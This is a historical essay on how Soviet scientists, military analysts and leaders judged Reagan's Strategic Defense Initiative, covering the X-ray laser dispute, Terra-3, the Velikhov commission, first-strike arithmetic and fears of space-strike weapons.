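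Soviet officials watched American tests. In 1984 the United States twice tested an air-launched anti-satellite missile, and two weeks after the second test the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, called Kontakt. Podvig considers this a direct response. He describes no comparable decision after the Army's Homing Overlay hit. However, the Reykjavik paper warned that the Americans were "close to completing" work on infrared homing for interceptors and that the Soviet Union had no such models. The Homing Overlay hit may have contributed to that judgment, but the passage does not mention it.

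### The X-ray laser

The boldest claims about SDI concerned an X-ray laser that no outsider could examine. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory were trying to power it with a nuclear explosion. Thin rods around a bomb would turn some of the explosion's energy into narrow beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed the rods. If each rod could point at a different missile, one bomb might destroy many. The scientists could test the idea only in underground nuclear explosions.

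Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was the laser's most influential champion. William Broad, a *New York Times* reporter, told the story in *Teller's War* (1992). In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser was entering its engineering phase. A year later he wrote to McFarlane and Paul Nitze about a far more powerful version. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive's desk might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles came within its view. Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé at Livermore, made similar claims in briefings to officials.

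Roy Woodruff, who directed the laboratory's weapons work, supported the research but thought these descriptions were badly misleading. The scientists were still trying to establish the basic physics, and the more powerful version existed only as a proposal. Woodruff drafted letters to correct Teller's, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985.

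The measurements were also in doubt. Livermore's instruments used beryllium mirrors to reflect the laser's X-rays into detectors, and scientists at Los Alamos suspected that the mirrors also emitted radiation when the bomb exploded. If so, the readings overstated the laser's brightness. American journalists reported the problem in November 1985, and Woodruff's dispute with Teller became public two years later. The GAO reviewed the accuracy of the laboratory's statements in 1988, too late to affect Soviet preparations for Reykjavik. Keyworth, who had received Teller's first letter, later called the claims about the laser "unadulterated lies", according to Yonas.

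The Reykjavik paper did not mention this doubt. According to its sources, the United States had conducted ten underground tests for an X-ray laser, at least three for weapons that would emit directed electromagnetic radiation, and two for weapons that would use a nuclear blast to propel metal fragments. The paper forecast full-scale development in the second half of the 1990s. The Soviet Union had carried out five X-ray laser tests since 1980 and had postponed three more because of its moratorium on nuclear testing.

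From these figures they concluded that the United States had "achieved results in this area which surpass those of our country", because the Americans had done more research, had better laboratories and had kept testing during the Soviet moratorium. All three reasons describe effort, and the section contains no estimate of how bright the American laser was or at what range its beam could do damage. They likewise took Washington's refusal to join the moratorium as a sign that it wanted to finish these weapons, although the United States also needed tests to develop ordinary warheads.

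This is the clearest documented case of Soviet officials inferring American success from American activity. Years later M. A. Gareev, a former deputy head of the Soviet General Staff, claimed that the Soviet Union had been ahead in X-ray lasers and had tested one successfully in the 1970s. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 1986 paper, which dates the first Soviet test to 1980. At the very least, Soviet specialists did not agree on who was ahead.

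### Budgets and confident statements

Soviet analysts could easily follow spending on SDI, but budgets were a poor guide to American progress, even for someone who had all the figures. It was natural to wonder why a government would spend billions of dollars on something that most of its scientists said could not work, and secret progress was one possible answer.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) reports that roughly $30 billion was spent on SDI in fiscal years 1985 to 1993, with more going to sensors than to either beam weapons or interceptors. It warns against comparing SDI's budgets directly with earlier spending on missile defense, because SDI had taken over projects that other parts of the Defense Department used to fund. An observer who ignored this would have overestimated the increase. Congress appropriated an average of 29 percent less than the administration requested, and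 the report criticizes the executive branch for repeatedly basing its plans on money it was unlikely to receive.

Plans for beam weapons were also too optimistic. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*, the SDI office planned in 1984 to spend roughly $5.7 billion on them over six years, but it spent about $4.9 billion over nine. Annual spending peaked at $827 million in fiscal year 1988 and then fell. Higher costs could also indicate trouble. In June 1986, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* reported that one contractor, a year into work on an airborne sensor, expected to exceed its budget by about $103 million, and that the Army had canceled a competing sensor.

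Official statements were no more reliable. In 1985 Reagan told visitors that SDI might soon protect the country as a roof keeps off rain, while General Abrahamson told people not to expect a perfect shield. Kenneth Adelman, who ran Reagan's arms control agency, later wrote that the president had "vastly exaggerated" the program when he said a system would be ready to deploy within a few years. Adelman thought such remarks must have confirmed Gorbachev's worst fears, but he was guessing at the Soviet reaction. Yonas, who knew the state of the work in 1986, recalls "few if any technical accomplishments" that could justify a great arms race.

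Some Soviet testimony suggests that Soviet experts believed the American optimism. In his memoirs, Evgeny Velikhov wrote that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990. *The strategic offense initiative* (Westwick, 2008) quotes the physicist Roald Sagdeev as saying, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." Neither man explains whether budgets, speeches or intelligence reports did the most to persuade people.

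George Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev was convinced at Reykjavik that the United States already possessed a successful technology. This is an American recollection from nearly thirty years later, and the paper prepared for the summit gives it little support. The paper expressed fear of an American lead in research, but it said the United States might start deploying space-based interceptors by 2000 and expected full-scale deployment of space-based defenses only after 2010.

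### What to make of the American critics

Soviet analysts also had to decide how much to trust the Americans who said SDI would fail. There were good reasons to believe them. The analysts could check the critics' arithmetic, and some of the critics, such as Carter, had seen classified research. Velikhov's group of scientists worked closely with American colleagues and published its own skeptical reports. The Soviet Union's mixed experience with beam weapons was another reason to believe the critics.

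A suspicious reader could dismiss the critics on the grounds that most did not know the latest secret results, that many opposed Reagan's policies, or that the United States had surprised its rivals before. Westwick notes that Western analysts at the time suggested that Soviet faith in American ingenuity helped explain Moscow's alarm. Their inference is plausible, but there is better evidence that some officials paid the critics too little attention. Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who helped coordinate arms control policy for the Central Committee, later regretted that Soviet specialists had neglected the work of American scholars such as Richard Garwin and Sidney Drell. Holloway likewise found little technical criticism of SDI in the four documents he published.

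Political news from Washington was just as hard to interpret. Physics Today (January 1987) reported that a member of a Defense Department panel doubted SDI would outlast Reagan's presidency. Conservative members of Congress had told Reagan that ten more years of feasibility studies were "not politically sustainable". An observer could take their impatience as a sign that the program was in trouble or that the Americans had something ready to deploy.

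Secrecy could hide failures as well as successes. In February 1989 a panel of the Army Science Board, which advised the Army on technology, reported that the data needed to tell warheads from decoys by their optical signals were "incomplete and rather poor". Almost every experiment had given anomalous results, and the panel said that researchers could not predict how even American targets would look in space. There is no sign that Soviet analysts saw this report. An analyst who assumed that classified results were better than published ones would have been wrong about telling warheads from decoys, one of the hardest problems in the midcourse phase.

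## What Soviet scientists and military analysts concluded

Soviet specialists could judge beam weapons from their own country's experience as well as from American evidence, because the Soviet Union had been trying to build them since the 1960s. In 1964 the physicists Nikolai Basov and Oleg Krokhin proposed using powerful lasers to destroy warheads near the end of their flight. Two years later the government approved a program called Terra-3 and put Basov, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the physics behind the laser, in charge of the science.

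Explosives powered Terra-3's main type of laser. A charge sent a shock wave through a gas, and the resulting flash broke up iodine compounds, which released a pulse of laser light. Each shot destroyed the laser. According to the website Military Review, the energy of a pulse rose from 20 joules in 1965 to about 1 million in 1969. But the early beams spread roughly a hundred times as much as the theoretical minimum. A spot a hundred times as wide covers 10,000 times the area, so a million-joule pulse would deliver no more energy to each square centimeter of a distant target than a 100-joule pulse with the minimum spread. The engineers then fed several of these beams into a second laser, which produced a single beam that spread less. By 1975 this arrangement had reached 90,000 joules.

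According to Podvig, Terra-3 ended in 1978 because it had failed to reach the performance needed to intercept warheads. Basov said in 1994 that his team had firmly established that nobody could shoot down a warhead with a laser. Soviet physicists had learned that even a very powerful laser can be far from a usable weapon. But Basov's conclusion does not settle whether SDI's lasers could have worked, because they would mainly have attacked rising missiles, which lack a warhead's heat shield.

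Other Soviet work gave mixed results. Engineers flew a laser of about 1 megawatt on a transport aircraft, but a space-based laser weapon begun in 1976 still had no suitable laser in 1984. The effort also left behind a large workforce of laser builders. *Academician Basov, high-power lasers and the antimissile defence problem* (Zarubin, 2002) describes the new research teams, design teams and test facilities that grew out of this work.

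### The Velikhov commission

Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission, which supervised the Soviet defense industry, asked a group of scientists and military and industry representatives to evaluate beam weapons. Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, chaired the group. The Washington Times reported that a CIA paper of March 1985 described him as a "central figure" in Soviet research on laser and particle-beam weapons. Westwick writes that the results of such research persuaded some Soviet scientists that the threat from SDI was overstated.

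According to Podvig, the commission's main conclusion was that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. His sources are a December 1986 memo and his 2002 interview with Nikolay Detinov, a former official who helped write a history of Soviet arms control decisions. The date is therefore better documented than the commission's reasoning.

The commission's finding of "unlikely before 2000" did not rule out beam weapons, and it was no more pessimistic than the Fletcher panel's forecast, which put solutions to the hardest problems between 1993 and 2003. A Soviet official could accept the finding and still expect American beam weapons early in the next century. That mattered to missile designers because the Soviet Union planned to deploy its next generation of strategic missiles from about the mid-1990s, and those missiles would still be in service when the first prototypes might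 appear. The finding also included no date for the collision interceptors that the Americans later put first.

According to Detinov, the internal reports also advised the government to continue research on beam weapons. Skeptics had good reason to recommend this, because research would show whether their forecast was wrong. The American critics Garwin and Pike took the same position in *Space weapons*, a pair of articles by them and Velikhov from May 1984. They wanted a ban on weapons in space but thought the United States should continue theoretical and laboratory work on defenses. The advice in the Soviet reports may have helped the Soviet defense industry argue for much larger programs.

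### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Velikhov also led a public group, the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat, which began at an Academy of Sciences conference in May 1983. Its members included geneticists and the director of the Hermitage Museum, but a small working group studied missile defense. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Academy's Institute of Space Research, led the working group with Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on American military policy. The title page of the group's 1984 report, which survives with the CIA's *Letter to John Holmfield (Sanitized)* (1985), lists nine authors. Six came from Sagdeev's institute and three from institutes that studied foreign affairs. Two retired generals served as consultants.

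The group's skepticism came partly from American scientists. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, recalls in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that American scientists had argued in 1964 that missile defenses would not work against a determined adversary. By 1983 the Soviet scientists were puzzled, and they asked Americans who had opposed missile defense whether they had changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired, replied that it had not. A few weeks later, as von Hippel recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), the federation received an invitation to Moscow for that November.

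The working group finished its first report the same month, and Velikhov published the main figures in his half of *Space weapons*. The group first considered a 5-megawatt laser with a 4-meter mirror, a prototype it thought the Americans could develop in eight to ten years. With 18 such stations, two would always be within range of the Soviet launch sites. They could destroy about 15 missiles in the first 100 seconds of a mass launch, or up to 100 if the launches were spread over 15 minutes. To destroy 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds, each station would need a 60-megawatt laser, a 15-meter mirror and 700 to 800 tons of fuel instead of 45.

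At a given distance, a beam's intensity is proportional to the laser's power and to the square of the mirror's diameter, so the larger station's beam would be 12 × (15/4)², or about 170, times as intense as the smaller station's. The smaller station took about 13 seconds to destroy a missile, so the larger one would take about 0.08 seconds. If two stations were again in range, each would have to destroy a missile every 0.2 seconds, which would leave about 0.12 seconds to swing its 15-meter mirror onto the next target, hundreds of times in a row.

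The Soviet scientists also thought that missiles able to withstand 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimeter would defeat the smaller system. By Carter's figures, the small laser in their example would take about 42 seconds to destroy a missile at the lower end of that range from 2,000 kilometers away, so two stations would stop only four or five missiles in 100 seconds. The two sides also agreed fairly closely on the cost of a defense, but less closely on the cost of defeating it.

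| | Committee of Soviet Scientists | American critics |
|---|---|---|
| Laser stations needed | About 50 large ones | 160 in Carter's main case; about 300 in the Union of Concerned Scientists' later estimate |
| Energy a hardened missile could withstand, per square centimeter | 10 to 20 kilojoules | 10 kilojoules (Carter) |
| Cost of the defense in space | About $400 billion for one layer | Perhaps $500 billion (Garwin and Pike) |
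| Cost of defeating it | 1 to 2 percent of the cost of the defense, or $4 billion to $8 billion for one layer | $21 billion for 1,400 small new missiles (Carter) |

The claim about countermeasures was the weakest part of the Soviet analysis. Velikhov gave the figure of 1 to 2 percent without estimating the cost of any specific countermeasure. Later statements were vaguer or more modest. In December 1985 he told reporters that Soviet scientists were developing responses twice as "cost-effective" as SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. A year later a panel of leading scientists told a Moscow news conference that orbiting mines, lasers, new missiles and other devices could defeat the system for "a fraction" of its cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

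Other estimates support the general claim more than the exact ratio. Carter's $21 billion is about 5 percent of the Soviet figure for one layer. The CIA (1987) estimated that a few hundred nuclear-armed anti-satellite interceptors, with their radars, would cost the Soviet Union less than 10 billion rubles, and as many as 1,200 about 25 billion. The number needed would depend largely on how well the Americans protected their satellites. In documents Podvig found, Soviet planners put the cost of one group of anti-satellite projects at less than 1 percent of the cost of their own program of space-based defenses and other space systems. But that compares two Soviet programs, so it does not show what defeating an American one would cost.

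The committee never ruled out that the Americans could build some kind of system. Sagdeev told an American magazine in April 1984 that "even if it would be possible to build such a system", it would not be an absolute shield. According to a newspaper account filed with the CIA's copy of the 1984 report, the committee considered much of the plan technically feasible, though immensely costly. The committee also added a chapter on attacks against targets on the ground. In 1986 Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kokoshin published the work as a book, *Weaponry in Space*.

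Soviet and American critics therefore agreed that a near-perfect shield was out of reach, that the satellites would be vulnerable, and that a partial defense would most help the side that struck first. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than it looks, because the two groups exchanged arguments and relied on many of the same American publications. Soviet scientists had a separate reason for doubt in Terra-3.

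The two groups differed in emphasis. The Americans were trying to stop their own government from wasting money and abandoning the ABM Treaty. The Soviet scientists were writing about a system aimed at their country and paid more attention to what an imperfect version might do. Velikhov thought the danger would be greater if both countries had space-based defenses than if only one did, because each would then have a reason to strike first.

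### The armed forces' own studies

The Soviet armed forces studied SDI separately, at levels ranging from the defense minister to departments of the services' research institutes. The minister, Dmitry Ustinov, held a series of meetings with Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, probably in 1983. In December 1985 an "SDI study group" from the Air Defense Forces gave a briefing that Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, recorded in his notes. Podvig describes the Soviet assessments as skeptical overall but gives no separate conclusion for the meetings or the study group, so it is unclear whether the officers agreed with Velikhov.

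Published military writing was mostly about the strategic balance. In June 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeated in *Pravda* the Soviet charge that a large defense in space would help the United States to strike first. He added that the Soviet Union would have to build up its offensive forces and add its own defenses. *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD* reprints parts of the article, which discusses the effects of a deployed system but not whether the Americans could build one.

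Soviet planners also treated an American defense as a possibility to prepare for. An internal January 1987 memo on future weapons for the missile forces and the navy compared four situations. In one, both countries kept to the existing treaties, and in another they kept the ABM Treaty and cut their offensive forces by half. In the other two, the United States left the ABM Treaty, either with Soviet forces at full strength or after both sides had halved theirs. The last case was the most awkward for Soviet planners because the defense would have only half as many missiles to stop.

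The armed forces also learned from work on their own defenses. Officers drew up requirements for future Soviet systems that proved technically unrealistic, and by 1987 Soviet estimates of what such systems could do were much more modest than in 1985.

### Separating analysis from diplomacy

The committee's reports were serious technical work, but they were also meant to influence people abroad. The 1984 report circulated in English with a copyright notice and called Reagan's promise of safety from nuclear missiles a mass deception. The American newspaper account is datelined January 7, 1985, the day Secretary of State Shultz and Foreign Minister Gromyko began talks in Geneva on resuming arms negotiations.

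Von Hippel saw both purposes early on. Writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), he found no sign that the working group had used secret Soviet information. Its members calculated from basic physics and cited Western magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The Soviet Union had no comparable magazine, so discussions between the two groups focused on American weapons. He thought this implicitly supported Moscow's claim that it only responded to American programs. But he also thought it wrong to dismiss the committee as propaganda, since its leaders cared about arms control and wanted to train younger scientists in it. Though sympathetic to the committee, he recalled in a later interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, thinking that Kokoshin's first role was to keep politically inexperienced scientists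 out of trouble.

The papers that Kataev left to the Hoover Institution in California are the best check on the public statements. Kataev advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990, and kept copies of official documents along with his own notes. Podvig used these papers to reconstruct what officials were deciding while the scientists were talking to the press.

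The sharpest contradictions in the Soviet position concern the country's own programs. On July 5, 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to American scientists that his country was not developing a large-scale missile defense or laying the foundation for one. Ten days later the leadership approved research meant to create, by 1995, the technical base for a layered defense on the ground and in space. That December, Velikhov and Sagdeev appeared with a general at a news conference, where Velikhov said that the Soviet Union was not getting involved in any "adventures" like Star Wars. This was narrowly defensible, because the July decision did not commit the country to deploying anything. His claim in the *Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*, for War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, is harder to defend. He said that the Soviet Union had no basic interest in an arms race because it had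 no private arms makers, but Kataev's papers show Soviet ministries using SDI to promote their own projects.

The public and private records agree much more closely on the technology. Podvig considers it "almost certain" that the Velikhov commission's conclusions resembled those of the published reports, and Soviet planners privately expected countermeasures to be cheap, as the scientists said in public. The doubts about SDI were therefore probably sincere. The archive is less reliable on exact costs. Podvig warns that estimates of Soviet military spending are very unreliable, and he judges the size of each program mainly by the hardware that engineers built and tested.

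## Why Soviet leaders still saw a threat

In a September 1985 interview with *Time*, Gorbachev called complete protection against Soviet retaliation "sheer fantasy", but added that a limited defense would be very dangerous. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*, a RAND study for the American Air Force, Lambeth and Lewis (1988) interpreted this as a sign that Soviet planners feared a leaky defense could intercept missiles that survived an American first strike.

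### The weakened retaliatory strike

Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads that can reach the United States, and the Americans build a defense that can destroy 1,400 of them. If the Soviet Union attacks first with all of them, 8,600 get through, and the defense makes almost no difference. Now suppose the United States attacks first and leaves only 1,500 Soviet warheads. The same defense destroys 1,400 of these, and 100 get through.

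The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on how the defense fails. The example assumes that the defense can stop a fixed number of warheads, as it would with 1,400 interceptors that never missed. A defense that stopped a fixed share of any attack would be far less useful to the side that struck first.

| Soviet warheads launched | Get through if the defense can stop 1,400 | Get through if the defense stops 14 percent |
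|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (full attack) | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| 5,000 | 3,600 | 4,300 |
| 3,000 | 1,600 | 2,580 |
| 1,500 (survivors of a first strike) | 100 | 1,290 |

A real defense would probably fall between the two. Carter's point that each layer has a limited stock of interceptors fits the middle column. Decoys that fool the sensors, or interceptors that often miss, would move the result toward the right-hand column.

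The timing of Soviet launches could also help the defense. Alexei Arbatov, a specialist on nuclear strategy at a Moscow research institute, argued in 1984 that an American first strike would hit Soviet command posts and communications as well as missiles. The Soviet reply would then be both small and "scattered", making it much easier for a space-based system to stop. *Soviet Views on SDI* (FitzGerald 1987) quotes his argument in a survey of what Soviet officials and officers wrote for domestic readers. The Committee of Soviet Scientists had also calculated that a laser defense could destroy several times as many missiles if the launches were spread out.

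The example depends most on the assumption that a first strike would destroy 85 percent of the Soviet warheads. For that to happen, the Americans would have to find submarines at sea, and Soviet leaders would have to wait for the attack to land before launching anything. Lambeth and Lewis thought that letting the United States shoot first went against everything known about Soviet military doctrine. If 3,000 warheads survived instead of 1,500, 1,600 would get through. Even 100 would be enough to devastate the largest American cities, so the example does not show that the United States could attack with the "impunity" that Soviet officials kept saying it wanted. Arbatov more carefully wrote that the system might create a possibility of blocking retaliation "or the illusion of a possibility". An American president who trusted the defense too much could be as dangerous as one who had a good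 defense, and Reagan showed little caution when he described SDI in public.

The argument fitted ideas that Soviet officials already held. FitzGerald traces them to a January 1977 speech in Tula, in which Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, denied that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority in order to strike first. From then on, Soviet writers used "superiority" to mean the ability to strike first and suffer only acceptable damage from retaliation, and they insisted that neither side could achieve it. "Parity" meant that each side could still deliver an annihilating blow after being hit. In these terms, SDI was an American attempt to regain superiority, which Brezhnev had declared out of reach. This helps explain how Andropov could make the first-strike charge four days after Reagan's speech, before anyone in Moscow had studied the program.

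A 1983 American intelligence estimate, which Podvig quotes, and Reagan's 1985 directive applied the same reasoning to Soviet defenses.

In the example, the first strike removes 8,500 warheads and the defense only 1,400. How dangerous SDI looked therefore depended mostly on American offensive weapons, which were improving quickly in 1983. The United States was developing the MX, a large land-based missile, and the Trident II, a new submarine missile. Evgeny Velikhov listed both as evidence of a first-strike policy, together with the Navstar navigation satellites and the new American missiles in Europe. Podvig writes that Soviet officials thought modernization had substantially increased the ability of American strategic forces to destroy Soviet weapons, and that they saw the missiles in Europe as an even more ominous step.

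In Europe, Soviet leaders worried most about the Pershing II missile, which the United States began deploying there in December 1983. It could in theory hit targets on Soviet territory at very short notice. If it could reach command posts before anyone had ordered a launch, fewer Soviet weapons would get away and those that did would be less well coordinated, making both of the example's assumptions more plausible. Before Reagan's speech, the Pershings had caused much more dispute than anything in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*. Podvig concludes that Moscow saw the missiles in Europe, the new strategic weapons and the proposed defense as a single coordinated effort to change the balance.

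Older Soviet officers had also lived through something like the example. Lambeth and Lewis note that in the early 1960s an American first strike could have destroyed most of the Soviet nuclear forces able to reach the United States. Surviving bombers would have had to get past about 2,000 fighter aircraft and several thousand antiaircraft missile and gun sites. Lambeth and Lewis believe the bitter memory of this period, which included the Cuban missile crisis, did much to start the Soviet buildup after 1964.

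A partial defense would have caused the Soviet Union trouble even without a full first strike. A limited Soviet attack of 200 warheads would fail completely against a defense that could stop 1,400. Soviet leaders would then have to choose between an all-out attack and none, while the United States could still threaten to use a few weapons at a time. Lambeth and Lewis thought this would make American threats in a European war more believable.

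But they doubted that Soviet leaders privately expected an American first strike. Congress, the public and the European allies would all have resisted such a strategy, and Moscow must have known it. White House staff were more dismissive. A memo in the Reagan Library, written while they were drafting a reply to Gorbachev in early 1986, called the first-strike argument "simply not going to fly" given what the Soviet Union was doing itself. That was a good debating point, but it did not refute the calculation behind the first-strike argument.

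### Weapons that could strike the ground

The second fear was that SDI's weapons could be used to attack the Soviet Union directly. Soviet officials spoke of "space-strike weapons" rather than use the program's official name. The Soviet military had coined the term for orbiting devices that could hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight. Westwick argues that historians have almost completely overlooked this fear, and that it helps explain why Soviet leaders were so upset about a shield they thought they could get around. A few orbiting lasers would be useless against a mass launch but might still hit a few important targets on the ground.

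Westwick gives the example of a 25-megawatt laser in orbit that delivers a kilojoule to each square centimeter of a rising missile. If it delivered similar energy to the ground, that would be far more than enough to start fires or kill people. Weapon designers were also discussing nuclear bombs that would channel their energy in one direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton bomb in a high orbit would emit a microwave beam strong enough to ruin electronics over an area larger than Moscow.

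Americans had raised the possibility of using space weapons offensively before the Soviets did. Edward Teller told Reagan in a letter of July 1982 that beam weapons in space could devastate civilian and military equipment over very large areas of enemy territory. In September 1983 the physicist Henry Kendall, who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Reuters that lasers and particle beams had offensive as well as defensive uses, according to Papers Past's *Developing ‘death ray’ from space*. That year Defense Minister Ustinov warned in *Pravda* about weapons in space that could be aimed at the whole planet. The Committee of Soviet Scientists wrote in a draft report that a space-based system could deliver a first strike, and in the published version that beams would be especially effective for "blinding the enemy's command centers".

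Gorbachev (1985), in *Cold War*, a letter to Reagan dated June 10, gave the fullest statement of the fear. He began with the familiar argument that uncertainty alone would make both sides build up their nuclear weapons, so even starting work on the missile defense program was destabilizing "regardless even of its final results". He then made a point he thought the public had missed, that Washington talked about defense but was developing a new offensive weapon, no less dangerous than nuclear arms. He argued that it made no difference whether missiles or lasers carried out a "first disarming strike", except that lasers could do it almost instantly.

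Two weeks earlier, two American analysts had finished a report that supported part of his argument. Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli worked for R&D Associates, a research company with close ties to the Pentagon's strategists. Latter had written a book with Teller and had introduced the idea of putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile, so he was not a typical critic of the arms race. The two men calculated how much heat orbiting lasers could deliver to an area on the ground, allowing for beam spread and air turbulence. They concluded that the lasers could be used against the cities they were supposed to protect, which would almost certainly burn down. A Soviet laser system strong enough to stop missiles could burn an American city in minutes and the whole country in minutes to hours. The only way to deter this would be to threaten retaliation, the arrangement Reagan wanted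 to escape.

A rough calculation shows why burning cities could be easier than stopping missiles. In Carter's main example, 160 lasers had to destroy 1,400 missiles in 150 seconds, and only about 15 of the lasers would be in position to fire. In an attack on cities, all 160 could take turns over several hours as their orbits carried them overhead. If each had enough fuel to fire for 150 seconds, together they could fire for 24,000 seconds. Carter's laser took 1.7 seconds to deliver 10 kilojoules to each square centimeter of a missile, so it could deliver one kilojoule in 0.17 seconds. The lasers could deliver that much energy to about 140,000 separate spots, or 1.4 million if a tenth of it were enough to start a fire. These figures ignore losses in the atmosphere.

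*SDI, a Two-Edged Sword*, a December 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, similarly estimated that a laser system able to handle 1,400 missiles could also start more than a million fires in 12 hours, at a time when about 6,400 broke out in the United States each day. The article noted that many of the proposed lasers could not start fires on the ground, because the upper atmosphere absorbs light at their wavelengths. The danger came mainly from lasers whose beams could pass through the air, such as a ground-based free-electron laser that would bounce its beam off mirrors in space.

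By the end of 1985 the State Department was taking the issue seriously. Gorbachev had talked about space-strike weapons at his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva that November, and Paul Nitze told Secretary of State Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced". The department had already asked for advice from a National Academy of Sciences committee that had become interested in the question because of Latter and Martinelli's report. In March 1986 the physicists Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin briefed the department on the committee's behalf.

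They concluded that space-strike weapons were technically feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Lasers would be an inefficient way to start fires and would not work against missile silos. They would be a greater threat to soft targets, such as aircraft on the ground or submarines in port. Their most potent use might be to blind soldiers or civilians over large areas, a point that troubled two of the experts who reviewed the briefing.

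This is compatible with Latter and Martinelli's claim that cities would burn, because lasers could do that and still be a poor substitute for existing weapons. But it contradicts Gorbachev's claim that lasers could carry out a disarming strike. Such a strike has to destroy nuclear forces, and most Soviet warheads on land-based missiles were in silos that lasers could not damage. The claim that a laser attack would be instantaneous was also misleading. Light crosses 1,000 kilometers in about three milliseconds, so the first target would have no warning, but the lasers would still have to attack their targets one after another.

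### Capability and intent

The academy's physicists also advised the State Department on what to tell the Soviets. Shultz had suggested that the United States might negotiate limits on space-strike weapons while keeping SDI. The physicists thought this unnecessary because American officials could truthfully say that offensive uses of SDI were neither emphasized nor intended. They admitted that their position raised a question of "intent vs. capability".

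Gorbachev had already rejected assurances of this kind. In his letter of June 1985, he told Reagan that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions in matters of national security, and that each had to judge a weapon by its capabilities, regardless of its stated purpose. The letter was still unanswered on July 18, when Matlock (1985), in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, reminded the national security adviser of it. Reagan (1985), in *Letter from Ronald Reagan to Mikhail Gorbachev (English version)*, replied by hand on November 28, nine days after the two men first met. He accepted that such matters "cannot be taken on faith", but then offered another assurance, that the United States had no intention of using its defenses to gain an advantage.

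The physicists had a better argument than Reagan's. A country with thousands of nuclear missiles has no reason to attack with lasers that do less damage and cannot reach silos. This argument assumes only that American leaders would choose the more effective weapon, so it does not require trust in their motives. Reagan also used it at Reykjavik, telling Gorbachev that no weapon was faster or more effective than a ballistic missile.

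But the argument covers only lasers used in place of nuclear missiles, and a Soviet planner would also have to consider the two used together. Lasers could attack bombers and radio antennas in the first seconds of a war, while the missiles were still on their way to the silos. The physicists' own list of soft targets included two kinds of nuclear forces that a first strike would have to destroy, bombers and submarines in port. Reagan's desire both to deploy SDI and to eliminate most nuclear warheads created a further problem. The Los Angeles Times article observed that lasers would matter little in a world with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but far more if most of them disappeared at about the time the United States deployed SDI.

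American officials asked Moscow for trust that they did not extend in return, since they judged Soviet missile defenses by what those defenses might do after a Soviet first strike. Shultz's idea of banning weapons designed to attack targets on the ground would have tested whether the Soviets mainly feared such attacks. If they did, they should have been interested in the ban, since they had been proposing one since 1983. If they had insisted on stopping the whole program anyway, the Americans would have learned that this fear was secondary.

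The evidence that Soviet leaders talked about space-strike weapons is very strong. They did so in public, in negotiations and in private letters to Reagan, and Gorbachev was still raising the subject at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Soviet designers were also working on such weapons. Podvig found projects for attacking the earth from space in the program the leadership approved five weeks after Gorbachev's letter. The evidence that fear of these weapons drove policy is weaker. Westwick claims only that "some" Soviets had this fear, and much of his material is statements meant for foreigners. Lambeth and Lewis found that the Soviet Air Force's monthly magazine ran six long articles on American military space programs in 1984 and 1985, none of which used the term "space-strike weapons". If Soviet officers had thought of SDI chiefly as a way to attack the ground, the term should have appeared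 there.

### American technology, surprise attack and parity

Soviet respect for American technology is fairly well documented. According to Yonas, Gorbachev's advisers told him before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union was about four to five years behind in research on the parts of a space-based defense. They also gave him a figure of 0.1 percent for the share of missiles that would get through a layered defense. Yonas counts this among the advisers' wild exaggerations, but the sentence he quotes describes what the Americans thought the system should achieve. The Pentagon's published example, with three layers that each stop 90 percent of the missiles reaching them, gives the same figure. The advisers seem to have repeated an American goal, and it is unclear whether they believed the Americans would reach it.

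General Sergei Lebedev of the General Staff was more open about how officers dealt with such claims. When the head of the SDI office announced "remarkable progress", Lebedev said that the Soviets had to believe him "in order to be on the safe side". He added that SDI did not look feasible yet, but that they feared it would reach a point where nobody could stop it.

Other Soviet statements were confident. In January 1985 Nikolai Basov, who had led the failed laser program Terra-3, said in Madrid that the Soviet Union would have no scientific problem developing lasers that could intercept missiles in space. Lambeth and Lewis thought that such boasts might hide private fears. They may have been right, but if both worried and confident statements are treated as signs of fear, no statement by a Soviet official could be evidence against that fear.

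Soviet leaders and their advisers could still respect American technology even if SDI failed. In November 1986 Velikhov told a German newspaper that he was seriously apprehensive about American progress in computers, accuracy and miniaturization, which he thought might one day allow the United States to attack Soviet strategic weapons without nuclear warheads. Gorbachev worried about the cost of keeping up, which could be high even if the American program never produced a weapon. Shortly before Reykjavik he said that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already "at the limit of our possibilities".

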